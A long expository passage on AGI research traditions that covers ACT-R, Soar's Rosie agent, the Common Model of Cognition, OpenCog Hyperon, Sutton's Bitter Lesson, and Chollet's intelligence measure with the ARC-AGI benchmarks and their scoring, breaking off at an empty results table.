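A negative B has no special meaning, because retrieval depends on how B compares with a threshold and with the activation of other chunks. In the standard version of the theory, retrieval time is proportional to e^(−activation), so if nothing else changes, the fact takes about three times as long to retrieve after the extra minute. Frequent use slows the decline, because each use adds its own term.

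The current context adds to B. Each cue the agent attends to passes activation to the chunks associated with it, but the total is fixed, so each cue passes less when there are more of them. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this part of the theory and uses it to design a similar measure for language models, but doesn't assume that the models' memory works the same way.

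### Fitting people and building machines

Equations like these let a modeller predict how long people will take over a task and which mistakes they will make, and then test those predictions in a laboratory. ACT-R's developers have also assigned its buffers to regions of the brain. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), this lets a model predict the relative timing and size of activity in those regions under different conditions, although researchers still have to estimate the shape of each region's response from the scans.

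Success in such tests is evidence that ACT-R works somewhat as people do, but not that it can do many things. For example, a calculator that took as long as people do and forgot to carry the one would be a better model of human arithmetic, even though it would be slower and less accurate than an ordinary calculator.

The two aims lead to different architectural choices. A rule that ACT-R has just learned starts with low utility, so the system has to learn it repeatedly before using it, whereas a new rule in Soar takes effect at once. This immediate effect is convenient in a robot but unlike how people learn. When Laird's group tried to match human learning closely, they had to modify Soar so that it also needed to learn a rule several times. Because ACT-R has few buffers, it must store intermediate results in long-term memory and fetch them back, which may resemble what people do in mental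 arithmetic. Soar keeps them in working memory, which has no size limit. People who use ACT-R for practical applications often add task-specific buffers, which weakens the claim that the architecture is fixed.

Human data can still help an engineer. Activation roughly estimates how likely a memory is to be useful again, and any system with a large memory needs such an estimate. Soar's designers took the idea from ACT-R for their semantic memory. Human limits are worth copying when they solve a problem that the machine also has, but a designer cannot tell which limits those are from a model's good fit to reaction times.

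### A common model, and scans of the brain

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model of the mind", now called the Common Model of Cognition. They drew it mainly from what Soar, ACT-R and a newer architecture, Sigma, had in common. Its five parts are perception, motor control, working memory, procedural memory for skills, and long-term memory for facts and experiences. Working memory connects the others. In the model, complex thought comes from many short cycles through these parts, with no separate module for planning or language.

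The model is deliberately incomplete. USC's *2017 Symposium* page, which invited researchers to discuss it, explains that something may be absent only because researchers haven't agreed about it yet. The proposal's main support was that independent projects had apparently converged. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, question the standard of evidence for this convergence, with good reason. Lebiere had long worked on ACT-R, and Rosenbloom helped create Soar before creating Sigma. All three architectures owe a great deal to Newell and have borrowed from one another, so some of what they share probably comes from this shared history.

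Brain scans provide evidence from outside this family. Researchers have matched each part of the model to a brain region. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, a study of Parkinson's disease, gives the usual scheme, in which working memory corresponds to the prefrontal cortex, procedural memory to the basal ganglia deep in the brain, and long-term memory to the hippocampus and the tissue around it. Researchers then compare different ways of connecting these regions. For each one, a program simulates how a signal from the task would spread, adjusts the connection strengths to match the scans, and penalises complexity.

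Steffen and Sibert (2025), in *Less Than the Sum of its Parts*, repeated an earlier comparison of this kind using scans of 100 people doing a task about social understanding. The Common Model beat six rivals, three that arranged the regions in a hierarchy and three that routed everything through a central hub. Researchers usually take for granted that a model predicts each region's activity better than a flat line at that region's average. Steffen and Sibert then checked whether this was true of the Common Model.

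| Region's role | People for whom the Common Model beat the flat line (of 100) | The six rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 94 | 95–97 |
| Working memory | 54 | 48–58 |
| Motor control | 45 | 39–43 |
| Procedural memory | 9 | 4–9 |
| Long-term memory | 5 | 5–10 |

The model fitted all five regions in only two people, and in four people it fitted none. The scans provide almost no information about the two long-term stores, which are central to Soar and ACT-R. This may be because the basal ganglia are small, deep and hard to scan, or because a region is equally active in both conditions of an experiment, which would hide its contribution. Steffen and Sibert therefore advise against dropping the poorly fitted regions from the model, but they doubt that such comparisons reliably identify the best model.

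*The Structured Mind at Rest* (2022) extended the method to people who had no task to do, by adding simulated task events to the analysis. This avoids depending on one particular task, but all seven wirings still connect the same five regions, so finding that one wiring is best can't show that those are the right parts. Even an accurate map of the brain's wiring wouldn't show that a machine with the same layout could learn whatever people can.

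### Rosie learns the rules of a game

A more direct test of a general architecture is whether it can learn a task its programmers did not prepare it for. Rosie, an agent that the University of Michigan's Soar group has developed since about 2011, learns new tasks from instructions in English. In *Learning Hierarchical Compositional Task Definitions through Online Situated Interactive Language Instruction*, Kirk (2019) taught it 60 games and puzzles.

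One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of pieces, one at a time, to another place without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. Rosie controlled a robot arm above a table with blocks on it. The teacher named the puzzle, set up the blocks and described the legal move, which is to put a clear block onto a clear object larger than the block. Rosie asked what "clear" meant, and the teacher answered that a location is clear if it isn't below an object. Rosie then asked about "larger than", and the teacher explained it by comparing volumes. Finally, the teacher described the goal and arranged the blocks to show it. Rosie said it had learned the puzzle and offered to solve it.

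For each definition, Rosie built a structure of simple tests and tried to match it to what it saw. "Clear", for instance, became the test that a thing isn't below any object. When Rosie couldn't match a word to the scene, it asked for an explanation, which could contain another unknown word. Working through the definitions produced impasses, and chunking turned the results into rules. Afterwards, recognising a game's goals and legal moves took on average about a twentieth of the earlier processing time. Rosie solved the puzzles by searching through the moves it had learned.

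Rosie had a great deal built in, although Kirk says that the agent can start with no knowledge specific to a task or domain. It already had names for colours, shapes and sizes, and for relations such as "on", "left of" and "diagonal". It could count, add, multiply and compare. It had actions for picking up, putting down, moving and writing, along with knowledge of their effects. It also had a parser for a restricted form of English and a general search procedure. Its built-in labels even included "missionary", "cannibal" and "bishop", which shows that somebody had thought about the games beforehand, although these were only labels and the teacher supplied the rules.

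The 60 tasks also overlap. They include three versions of the Tower of Hanoi and eleven grid-filling puzzles, including Sudoku and several related ones. This overlap helped in studying whether Rosie could reuse what it had learned. Kirk taught it 40 of the games in 1,000 random orders. Killer Sudoku, which adds sums to the usual rules, took 239 words to teach when it came first and less than a third as many when it came last. Earlier learning helped very little with the Frogs and Toads puzzle, because the only concept it shared with the other games was "clear".

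Rosie sometimes reuses what it has learned where it doesn't apply. If a teacher says that a yellow banana is ripe, Rosie concludes that anything yellow is ripe. Kirk chose this behaviour because it lets the teacher use fewer words, and it caused little trouble in these games. Rosie also can't learn rules that refer to past events, and it slows down when there are many objects, so it learned Othello on a five-by-five board. The experiments assumed that the teacher made no mistakes and that Rosie could see everything relevant.

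Rosie's teacher doesn't need to know how the existing code works, as a programmer would, because Rosie finds the gaps in its own knowledge and asks about them. The teacher must first learn which sentences Rosie understands, so a sceptic could still call this programming in a very restricted form of English. Rosie nevertheless meets Laird and Wray's first requirement, that a system take on new tasks without reprogramming, though only for one family of tasks.

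Kirk contrasts Rosie with game-playing programs such as Deep Blue, which play very well but rely on their programmers to supply the legal moves. Unlike them, Rosie learns what the game is, though not how to play it well. Laird reports that Rosie doesn't get very far without close human guidance and, in particular, can't form new abstract concepts by itself.

### Joining the architectures to language models

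Language models have a command of ordinary English and vast general knowledge, the things Rosie most obviously lacked. According to Soar's publications page, Laird's group was already studying how to extract knowledge for new tasks from these models in 2022. More recent systems put the model in several different places.

In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), a Soar agent still keeps the memories, makes the decisions and controls the robot. A language model supplies knowledge and translates between everyday language and the agent's symbols. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar's rules from plain-language descriptions, a job that has always required a specialist.

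*CogRec* (2025), a product recommendation system, queries a language model when Soar reaches an impasse because it lacks the knowledge to decide. This suits the architecture well, because an impasse identifies exactly what is missing and chunking can store the answer for reuse. But chunking could also turn the model's mistake into a permanent rule, which matters more when the agent is driving a robot than when it is choosing a film.

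Other researchers start with a language model and borrow parts of these architectures for the software around it. CoALA, a widely used scheme, sorts an agent's memory into working, episodic, semantic and procedural stores, much as Soar does. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that this borrowing can lose a safeguard. Soar and ACT-R are closed systems that keep their kinds of memory strictly separate, so a rule for doing something can't silently alter the record of a past event. An agent that stores its memories as text and lets a model rewrite them lacks this protection unless someone builds it in.

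The names used in cognitive architectures are also easier to borrow than the mechanisms. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) notes that ACT-R's memory does more than store things, because activation limits what the agent can retrieve and utility guides what it does next. A folder of notes labelled "semantic memory" has neither mechanism. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) borrows more of how ACT-R works, using activation to choose which memories a language model sees.

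These combinations support part of Newell's programme. Language models contain a great deal of knowledge, but their builders still need a way to decide what to remember, when to deliberate, and how to retain the result. Soar and ACT-R have detailed methods for all three. People had to describe every problem to the General Problem Solver, and Soar's designers spent decades looking for a way for an agent to acquire that knowledge itself. In the combined systems, however, much of it comes from outside the architecture, from a language model trained on text.

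## OpenCog, and what the architecture tradition achieved

Soar responds to every impasse with the same cycle of proposing, choosing and applying operators. Ben Goertzel thinks a general system needs several quite different methods of learning and reasoning, because each suits a different kind of knowledge. He thinks the methods must also share one memory, so that when one gets stuck, another can continue from its partial results. Goertzel calls this cognitive synergy, and he and a changing group of colleagues designed the OpenCog architecture around it.

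### When a method gets stuck

In most kinds of search, the number of possibilities multiplies at each step. A reasoner that can apply any of 20 rules at each step has 3.2 million possible five-step chains. A method that evolves computer programs also has an enormous number of variants to try, but it may reach a solution in a few steps where the reasoner would need many.

Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, measures how stuck a method is. For each state it could bring about next, the method estimates how far that state would further the system's goals and how likely the method is to reach it, and weights both estimates by the evidence for them. Suppose the best available state would achieve half of the system's goals, the method has an 80% chance of reaching it, and the evidence weights are 0.9 and 0.5. The method's confidence is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18,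 and it is stuck to a degree of 1 − 0.18 = 0.82.

Two methods have synergy if there are many situations in which exactly one of them is stuck. Suppose each gets stuck in 40 situations out of 100. If these are the same 40, having both methods doesn't help in any of them, but if the two sets don't overlap, at least one method can always proceed.

This definition has a flaw, because a method that never gets stuck would have perfect synergy with one that always does, although the second contributes nothing. Goertzel's paper excludes such pairs by also requiring that translating a problem into the other method's terms, solving it there and translating the answer back often take far fewer resources than continuing with the first method. The two methods must therefore be different enough not to get stuck on the same problems, but similar enough that translation doesn't take too many resources. Goertzel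 conjectures that synergy works this way but does not prove it.

### From "nice" to "helpful"

OpenCog keeps its knowledge in the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links. A link can connect several nodes or point to another link, so the network can represent a statement about a statement, such as "Ann doubts that Bob is nice". Each node or link can carry numbers, such as its probability and its current importance.

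Several methods work on this network. PLN is the probabilistic logic that other researchers have compared with NARS. MOSES evolves small programs by varying them and keeping those that do best. ECAN allocates attention by spreading importance from one part of the network to its neighbours.

In Goertzel's example, the system has concluded that Bob is nice and could go on to conclude that Bob is helpful. Goertzel gives only an outline, but the process might go like this:

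1. PLN starts from "Bob is nice" and looks for what follows. The network holds hundreds of facts about nice people, but none connects niceness strongly with helpfulness, so PLN is stuck.
2. The system turns the question into a program that takes a person and returns whether that person is helpful. It can do this because of the Curry–Howard correspondence, a mathematical result that matches proofs with programs.
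3. MOSES starts from the simple program "helpful if nice" and tries variations on the people in memory. It finds that nice people who live nearby have nearly always helped.
4. The system translates this program back into a logical statement with a probability, and PLN applies it to Bob, who lives nearby.

ECAN affects every step. Whenever a method uses the node for Bob, ECAN raises that node's importance and spreads some of it to connected nodes, such as the one for Bob's street. PLN and MOSES favour important nodes, so they are more likely to use the information about where Bob lives. ECAN can then also spread importance along the new link between living nearby and being helpful.

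An ordinary statistics program could have found this rule. Synergy would be valuable only if such exchanges happened constantly, and with little computation, across a very large network. Goertzel concedes that the arguments about OpenCog are "hand-wavy", and that nobody had systematically tested one of the proposed synergies, between two ways of forming new concepts. His paper doesn't report a direct test, which would give the same tasks and the same computing budget to each method alone and then to all of them together.

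*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) goes further and treats every method as a specialised version of one universal procedure, which builds a model that fits the system's observations and uses it to infer what will achieve the system's goals. This resembles AIXI and has a similar weakness as a design target, because designers still have to choose the specialised versions.

### From Webmind to Hyperon

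*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenCog's first predecessor, Webmind, as a late-1990s attempt to run large numbers of pattern-finding agents across the internet, which was too much for the technology of the time. Its successor, Novamente, whose team included Pei Wang, was built around a shared network. In 2008 the group released large parts of Novamente as the open-source OpenCog. By about 2020 the developers found OpenCog hard to use and scale up. When they connected it to neural networks, it was much slower than the networks' own software. They decided to rebuild it almost from scratch as Hyperon.

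Hyperon keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language called MeTTa, whose programs are stored as pieces of the network. If the network holds the facts that Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot, a short MeTTa program can search for matches to "*x* is a robot" and return "I know Sophia the robot". Because this program is in the same network as the facts, another program can find and rewrite it in the same way. In principle, the system could therefore reason about its own methods and improve them, which is much harder when they are ordinary code outside its memory.

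The first public release, Hyperon Alpha 1, contains a fast Atomspace and the MeTTa language, according to ASI Alliance's *What exactly is the Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1?*. These are tools for building a general system. In the ASI Alliance announcement, Goertzel called their speed a major milestone but said the framework still needed work.

In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, written after the 2026 AGI conference, Goertzel warns against combining dozens of AI components in one agent and tuning them all at once, which would be "an intractable global optimization problem". The team plans to start with agents based on a system called OmegaClaw, measure their performance, and improve them step by step. This caution is sensible, but it also exposes a difficulty with cognitive synergy. If methods depend on each other's intermediate results, changing one can disrupt the others.

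The OpenCog line's demonstrated results are modest compared with its design. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) lists a virtual dog that learned to play fetch and a program that sorted documents by their authors and citations. Goertzel and colleagues also report some limited practical uses in language processing and signal analysis. For Hyperon, they describe a very short MeTTa program for an unusual version of set theory in which a set can contain itself. They call the early applications "potential".

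### What 84 architectures could do

OpenCog's record is fairly typical. Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined 84 architectures, 49 of them still active, and more than 900 projects that used them. They left out architectures with no working implementation or practical application, so their sample probably makes the field look more successful than it is.

Most of the work had gone into memory, learning, reasoning and choosing actions. Almost half of the architectures had no vision, about a third could monitor their own thinking, and seven could do something creative, such as improvising music. No architecture came close to covering even the survey's restricted list of abilities.

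More than a third of the projects reproduced psychology experiments, and nearly a quarter involved robots. The robots usually worked under easy conditions. They looked for red balls or soda cans, some recognised objects by printed barcodes, and one practised its grip on plush toys. But a few systems did real jobs. An architecture called RCS ran an automated stamp distribution centre for the US Postal Service, and Thorisson and Helgason mention a US Navy program, the forerunner of the LIDA architecture, that negotiated sailors' next assignments.

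The most damaging finding, from Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey, is that most architectures couldn't carry knowledge over from one task to the next. For each new task, researchers made a separate model or supplied different parameters or a different knowledge base. Soar, for example, played board games, controlled robots and simulated fighter pilots through several programs that shared its machinery. Kotseruba and Tsotsos give SPA, an architecture made of simulated neurons, as an exception because it could perform eight unrelated tasks without being reset.

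Newell's programme always allowed knowledge to differ between tasks, so separate knowledge bases don't refute it. But if people prepare each knowledge base, the system itself has not acquired the knowledge. Rosie later did better at acquiring knowledge, though only within one family of tasks.

### Why nobody could say which was best

The Tower of Hanoi, with the related Tower of London, was the only psychological task that several architectures had reproduced, but researchers compared the architectures' results with different human data. Published descriptions often left out technical details, and only a third of the projects released their code. A survey can record that an architecture has a memory for past events, but not how good that memory is or whether somebody added it for a single project. Rosie's vision, for example, is part of Rosie but not of Soar. Kotseruba and Tsotsos therefore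 advise against using their survey to compare architectures.

Thorisson and Helgason also found that architectures had been demonstrated on largely different tasks and shared no mature benchmark, but they ranked nine of them. They imagined a robot that could explore Mars, the Sahara or the Amazon jungle without special preparation. They then gave each architecture up to five points for handling time, managing limited resources, learning, and learning how to learn.

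| Architecture | Points out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Ikon Flux | 17 |
| CLARION, LIDA, NARS | 15 each |
| OSCAR | 9 |
| Ymir | 8 |
| Soar, AKIRA | 7 each |
| ACT-R | 6 |

The winner, Ikon Flux, was a forerunner of AERA from Thórisson's own university. Thórisson and Helgason admit that it had not yet been rigorously evaluated. Soar and ACT-R, which had far longer track records, came near the bottom. The scores mainly reflect what each design might support, so they are weak evidence of what the systems can do.

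Their criticism of Soar is more useful than the ranking. They argue that Soar is built on the assumption that it can process all its sensory input, and that its decision cycle is strictly sequential, so adding processors wouldn't help much. They also doubt that designers can add a missing ability, such as working to deadlines, to a large system that wasn't planned for it.

Researchers are still looking for a common basis for comparing architectures. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) uses category theory, the mathematics of structures and the mappings between them. One of the tradition's more lasting results is the Common Model of Cognition, which already provides a shared vocabulary. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) uses the model to explain how an agent could think about its own thinking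 without a special module. The agent would represent its own abilities and processes in working memory, where its ordinary reasoning could use them.

### The bitter lesson

By 2016, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos noted, specialised programs already matched or beat people at tasks such as classifying images and recognising faces, while cognitive architectures lagged well behind. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton offers an explanation that applies to AI as a whole. He argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, and by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He adds that researchers tend to plan as if the computation available to them were fixed.

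*Researchers often build their own knowledge into their systems.* This is true. Early speech recognisers, for instance, contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton also objects to "building in how we think we think", which describes many cognitive architectures, even if, as their designers might say, a decision cycle or a memory for past events contains no knowledge of speech or chess.

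Built-in knowledge is satisfying to the researcher and helps in the short term, though not always. For example, Rosie's built-in colours, sizes and spatial relations let it learn a puzzle from a few sentences.

In the long run, such systems stop improving and can even hold back progress. Sutton gives two reasons. Time spent encoding knowledge cannot go to other work, and the encoded knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to use more computation. The trouble OpenCog's developers had with speed and scale looks like an example of this complication.

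Some designers of cognitive architectures had already accepted much of this premise. Seven years before Sutton's essay, Thorisson and Helgason called methods that rely solely on hand-building "doomed", because no human team could manage a system of the necessary size. They wanted systems that organise their own growth. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) still criticises the need for developers to specify both an architecture's components and the rules for how they interact. It proposes starting with a few reflexes and letting the other abilities develop.

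*Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up search and learning.* Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In chess, Deep Blue beat Kasparov with massive search. Go programs succeeded about 20 years later with search and learning from self-play. Statistical methods won an early competition in speech recognition, and neural networks replaced hand-designed features in computer vision. Language models, most of which came after the essay, are a larger but more ambiguous case. Nobody programmed their knowledge into them, but they learned much of it from text people had written.

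The four premises describe a strong historical pattern, but Sutton chose the cases, and in all of them it was fairly easy to tell which system did better. Clear scoring helps when a program can learn from millions of attempts, but it is less clear how to score progress towards a mind that can do many things.

The premises also don't show that all built-in structure is a mistake. Sutton notes that vision networks still use convolution, a structure chosen by people that applies the same pattern detector across a whole image. The exhaustive searcher has no guiding structure, and it would take far too long to be useful. Sutton recommends building in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture the world's complexity themselves. A general-purpose memory might count as one, so Sutton and the architects may disagree more about how much structure people should design than about whether to have any.

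### Architecture around a language model

Alexey Potapov, a leading Hyperon developer, replies for the architects in the 2023 overview, comparing a language model to a "language reflex" and saying that it lacks memory and a model of the world. Suppose the language model plays chess by calling MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games, and a user asks for checkmate with a rook. The language model has no access to the position on the board, and MuZero, which has it, can't take account of the request. Potapov concludes that language and chess need a shared representation, which Hyperon would provide in the Atomspace.

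One very large network might learn such a representation by itself. Potapov answers that this would take far more computation and data than were available. Sutton warns against this kind of answer in his essay, because it treats the computation available in 2023 as a lasting limit.

Potapov's better evidence is that programmers had already written dozens of wrappers around language models, such as AutoGPT and Voyager, to control them and make up for what they lacked. Potapov objects that these wrappers are improvised and hard to combine. Their existence still suggests that the models were missing some of the functions the architects had identified, even if the architects' own mechanisms were not needed to supply them.

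In Hyperon's design, the language model handles much of the language, acts as one of several long-term memories, and supplies quick reactions and more deliberate ideas. Other methods can check its output against facts in the Atomspace. Goertzel and colleagues argue that working memory must be symbolic because a system has to combine its contents in many ways. This argument, like Laird and Wray's for requiring a symbol system, shows only that the contents must be combinable.

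The HyperClaw project applies some of this design. Video Highlight's *Hyperclaw*, an automated summary of a video about the project, describes a structured record of the work in progress, a common interface to different AI tools, and MeTTa rules for choosing which tool gets attention. Some rules govern individual steps and others the general direction. The first version coordinates several language models on research tasks, for instance in quantitative finance. PLN and MOSES are due to work together over a shared Atomspace only in the second version, so the first does not test cognitive synergy, the central idea.

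Hand-built structure can also save a lot of money. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network for ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each, and it did better when combined with a neural system. Case and Danger say they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. Their result fits Sutton's second premise, since built-in knowledge helps most when computation is scarce.

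The software around a language model can greatly affect how well it performs. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this test with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state between requests. The architects were right that a system needs to keep track of what it is doing from one step to the next. But the adapter did this by keeping what the model had produced, without a logic like PLN or specialised memories like Soar's.

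## Learning new skills efficiently

The ARC tests, of which ARC-AGI-3 is the latest, grew out of *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which objected that AI labs kept presenting victories in single games as steps towards general intelligence. Chollet, then at Google, thought these victories showed little, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance without building a system that learns well.

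### Two ways to buy skill

Developers can make a system perform well on a task by building in their own knowledge of it. For example, an engineer might work out how to solve one kind of IQ-test problem and write the solution as a program. The program would solve those problems, but nobody would expect it to solve a different kind.

Developers can also use large amounts of training data to produce skill in a program that hardly generalises at all. For example, a program could play a video game by finding the stored situation most like the present one and repeating the move stored with it. Its developers can generate as much play as they like, and if they store enough of it, some stored situation will always be close enough for the program to play brilliantly.

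Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the team video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try.

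Such feats mislead us because, as Wang argued about IQ tests, skill is good evidence of learning ability only in people, who start out much alike. To judge a machine's learning ability from its skill, we also need to know what it started with and how much practice it had.

### The definition, term by term

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, the rate at which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

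value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average contribution over all the tasks in the scope.

The scope is the set of tasks that count, and a task's value is how much we care about it. Legg and Hutter included every computable environment. Chollet thinks somebody has to choose the scope, and he chooses tasks that people can learn, partly because human intelligence is specialised too. Skill is a fixed standard of performance that every system in the comparison must be able to reach.

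The other three terms rely on Kolmogorov complexity. Priors and experience are both shares of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share that the system's initial state already supplies. Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing about birds adds almost nothing to a chess learner's priors. Experience is the share that training supplies, counting at each step only information that is relevant and still new to the system. If a quick learner has grasped everything after ten lessons, the next ninety add nothing to its experience, while all hundred count for a slow learner who needs them.

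Generalization difficulty is the share of a task's solution that is still missing when we have both the system's initial state and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. Chollet gives the example of labelling points on a line. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

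Suppose the shortest good program for some task is 1,000 bits long, and two learners each start with 200 bits of it. One needs 300 bits' worth of experience to reach the required skill, and the other needs 600. The generalization difficulty is 0.4 for both. Ignoring the terms for value and skill, the first scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8 and the second scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5. A program with the whole solution built in, such as Deep Blue for chess, has a generalization difficulty of zero, so it scores zero.

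Oddly, this treatment of difficulty gives a task no weight if the simplest rule that fits the training data is also the right one, however hard that rule was to find. For example, a physicist who found a simple law from a handful of measurements would get no credit for it.

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, raises a more technical objection. Chollet calculates difficulty by dividing one complexity by another, but changing the programming language can add a constant to every complexity and so change the result. If the complexities are 1 and 100, the difficulty is 0.01, but in a language that adds a million to both, it is almost 1. Universal intelligence has the same reference-machine problem, and in both cases no computer can calculate the quantities. Gurevich concludes that the mathematics can serve only as inspiration, but finds it hard to dispute that learning efficiently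 is a sign of intelligence. Chollet presented his definition as useful and never claimed it was the only correct one.

The exhaustive searcher does worse on Chollet's measure than it might on universal intelligence. Neither measure penalizes computing time, but a searcher with a few examples and no way to check its answer will choose the shortest program that fits them. On any task that is difficult by Chollet's definition, that program will not perform well enough. A newborn does well because the measure counts what it can learn from experience.

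Chollet separates the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, which only acts. A language model with frozen weights is harder to classify. It is in one sense a skill program, the finished product of its training, but the model and the text in its context together seem to form a system that learns.

### Coloured grids

Nobody can compute the formula, so Chollet built a test meant to control its terms. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 tasks. Each has its own rule and comes with about three examples, which limits experience. To limit priors, Chollet designed the tasks to assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that people have from a very early age.

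Every example is a pair of grids of coloured cells, an input and an output. In one of Chollet's tasks, the input contains several small shapes and the output contains just one. Suppose the first input has three crosses and two smaller squares, and the output is a cross. The rule might be to copy the cross, the largest shape or the most common shape. In the second example, the output is a square, and squares are the most common shape but not the largest, so only copying the most common shape fits both examples. The test-taker then gets a new input and must build the whole output grid, including its size. An answer with any wrong cell gets no marks, but the test-taker has a few attempts (three in 2019, later two).

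In 2019 Chollet thought that no existing machine-learning technique could make meaningful progress on ARC. He suggested searching for short programs built from hand-coded pieces of Core Knowledge. This approach looked right for some years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition in 2020 scored about 20% with such a search. In 2024 a neural network that adjusted its weights on each puzzle's own examples reached 53.5%. OpenAI then released o1 and o3, language models that reason at length before they answer, and by autumn 2026 the leading models scored 98.5%.

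The winning systems learned from enormous amounts of text and had no hand-coded Core Knowledge. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) suggest in *ARC Prize 2025* that we can regard a chain of reasoning as a program in ordinary language. On that view, the 2019 forecast looks more accurate.

A high score on ARC is also different from high intelligence by Chollet's formula, which divides by priors and experience. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers, starts each puzzle from random settings and learns from that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Large language models score far higher but start with far more relevant knowledge, and nobody knows which would rank higher by the formula.

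### Harder grids, and a leak

ARC-AGI-2 was released in March 2025 with the same format as the previous version, but its rules take several steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 on the previous version. OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, one contributor cited this as strong evidence against very near-term AGI and recommended the leaderboard as the best available measure of progress.

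Scores then rose quickly. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% at $1.90 per task, and GPT-6 reached 95.0% in September 2026. At least two people had solved each task, but a typical person could not necessarily solve them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the human baseline at around 50%.

Some of the progress may come from training on similar puzzles rather than from more efficient learning. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it gave the model grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still used ARC's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, though they can't tell whether anyone intended this or how much it helped. A company could also use a model to generate millions of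 similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the results. The private tasks would then be new to the model but not very different from its training data.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 games. Each shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the rules are or what counts as winning. A model is told only that it is playing a game and should win.

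In a game called ls20, for example, the player carries a symbol and has to change it until it matches a target. Some markers rotate the symbol and others recolour it. The player also has limited energy, and each refuelling station works only once. The player has to discover all of this by trying things, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. The private ones are harder, and their designers deliberately made them unlike the public ones.

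For comparison, the foundation recruited about ten members of the public in San Francisco for each game, none of whom had seen it before. The human baseline for a level was at first the second-best player's number of actions, and is now the median among the people who completed it. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people beat each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, while only two of fourteen finished another. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%, so 100% is well above a typical person's score.

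ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* divides the human baseline by the agent's number of actions and squares the result. On a level where the human baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 has an efficiency of 0.5 and scores 25%.

| Agent's actions (people need 20) | Efficiency | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 115% (the maximum) |
| 20 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4% |

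Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, so an agent that completes all but the last can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The official runs stop an agent when it has used five times as many actions as the human. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, complains that the human baseline is noisy and that squaring punishes below-human performance for no reason. The designers do have a reason, which is that an agent taking twice as many actions as people would otherwise still get half marks. But the complaint matters for reading the early results. An agent that completed every level of every game with five times the human number of actions would score 4%, so a score near zero doesn't mean that a model learned almost nothing.

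### From below 1% to 100%

The foundation initially said it used no harness for official scores, although a minimal interface passed the grids to the model and carried its replies forward. The foundation now calls its minimal set-up the Standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

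| 2026 | Model | Score on private games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
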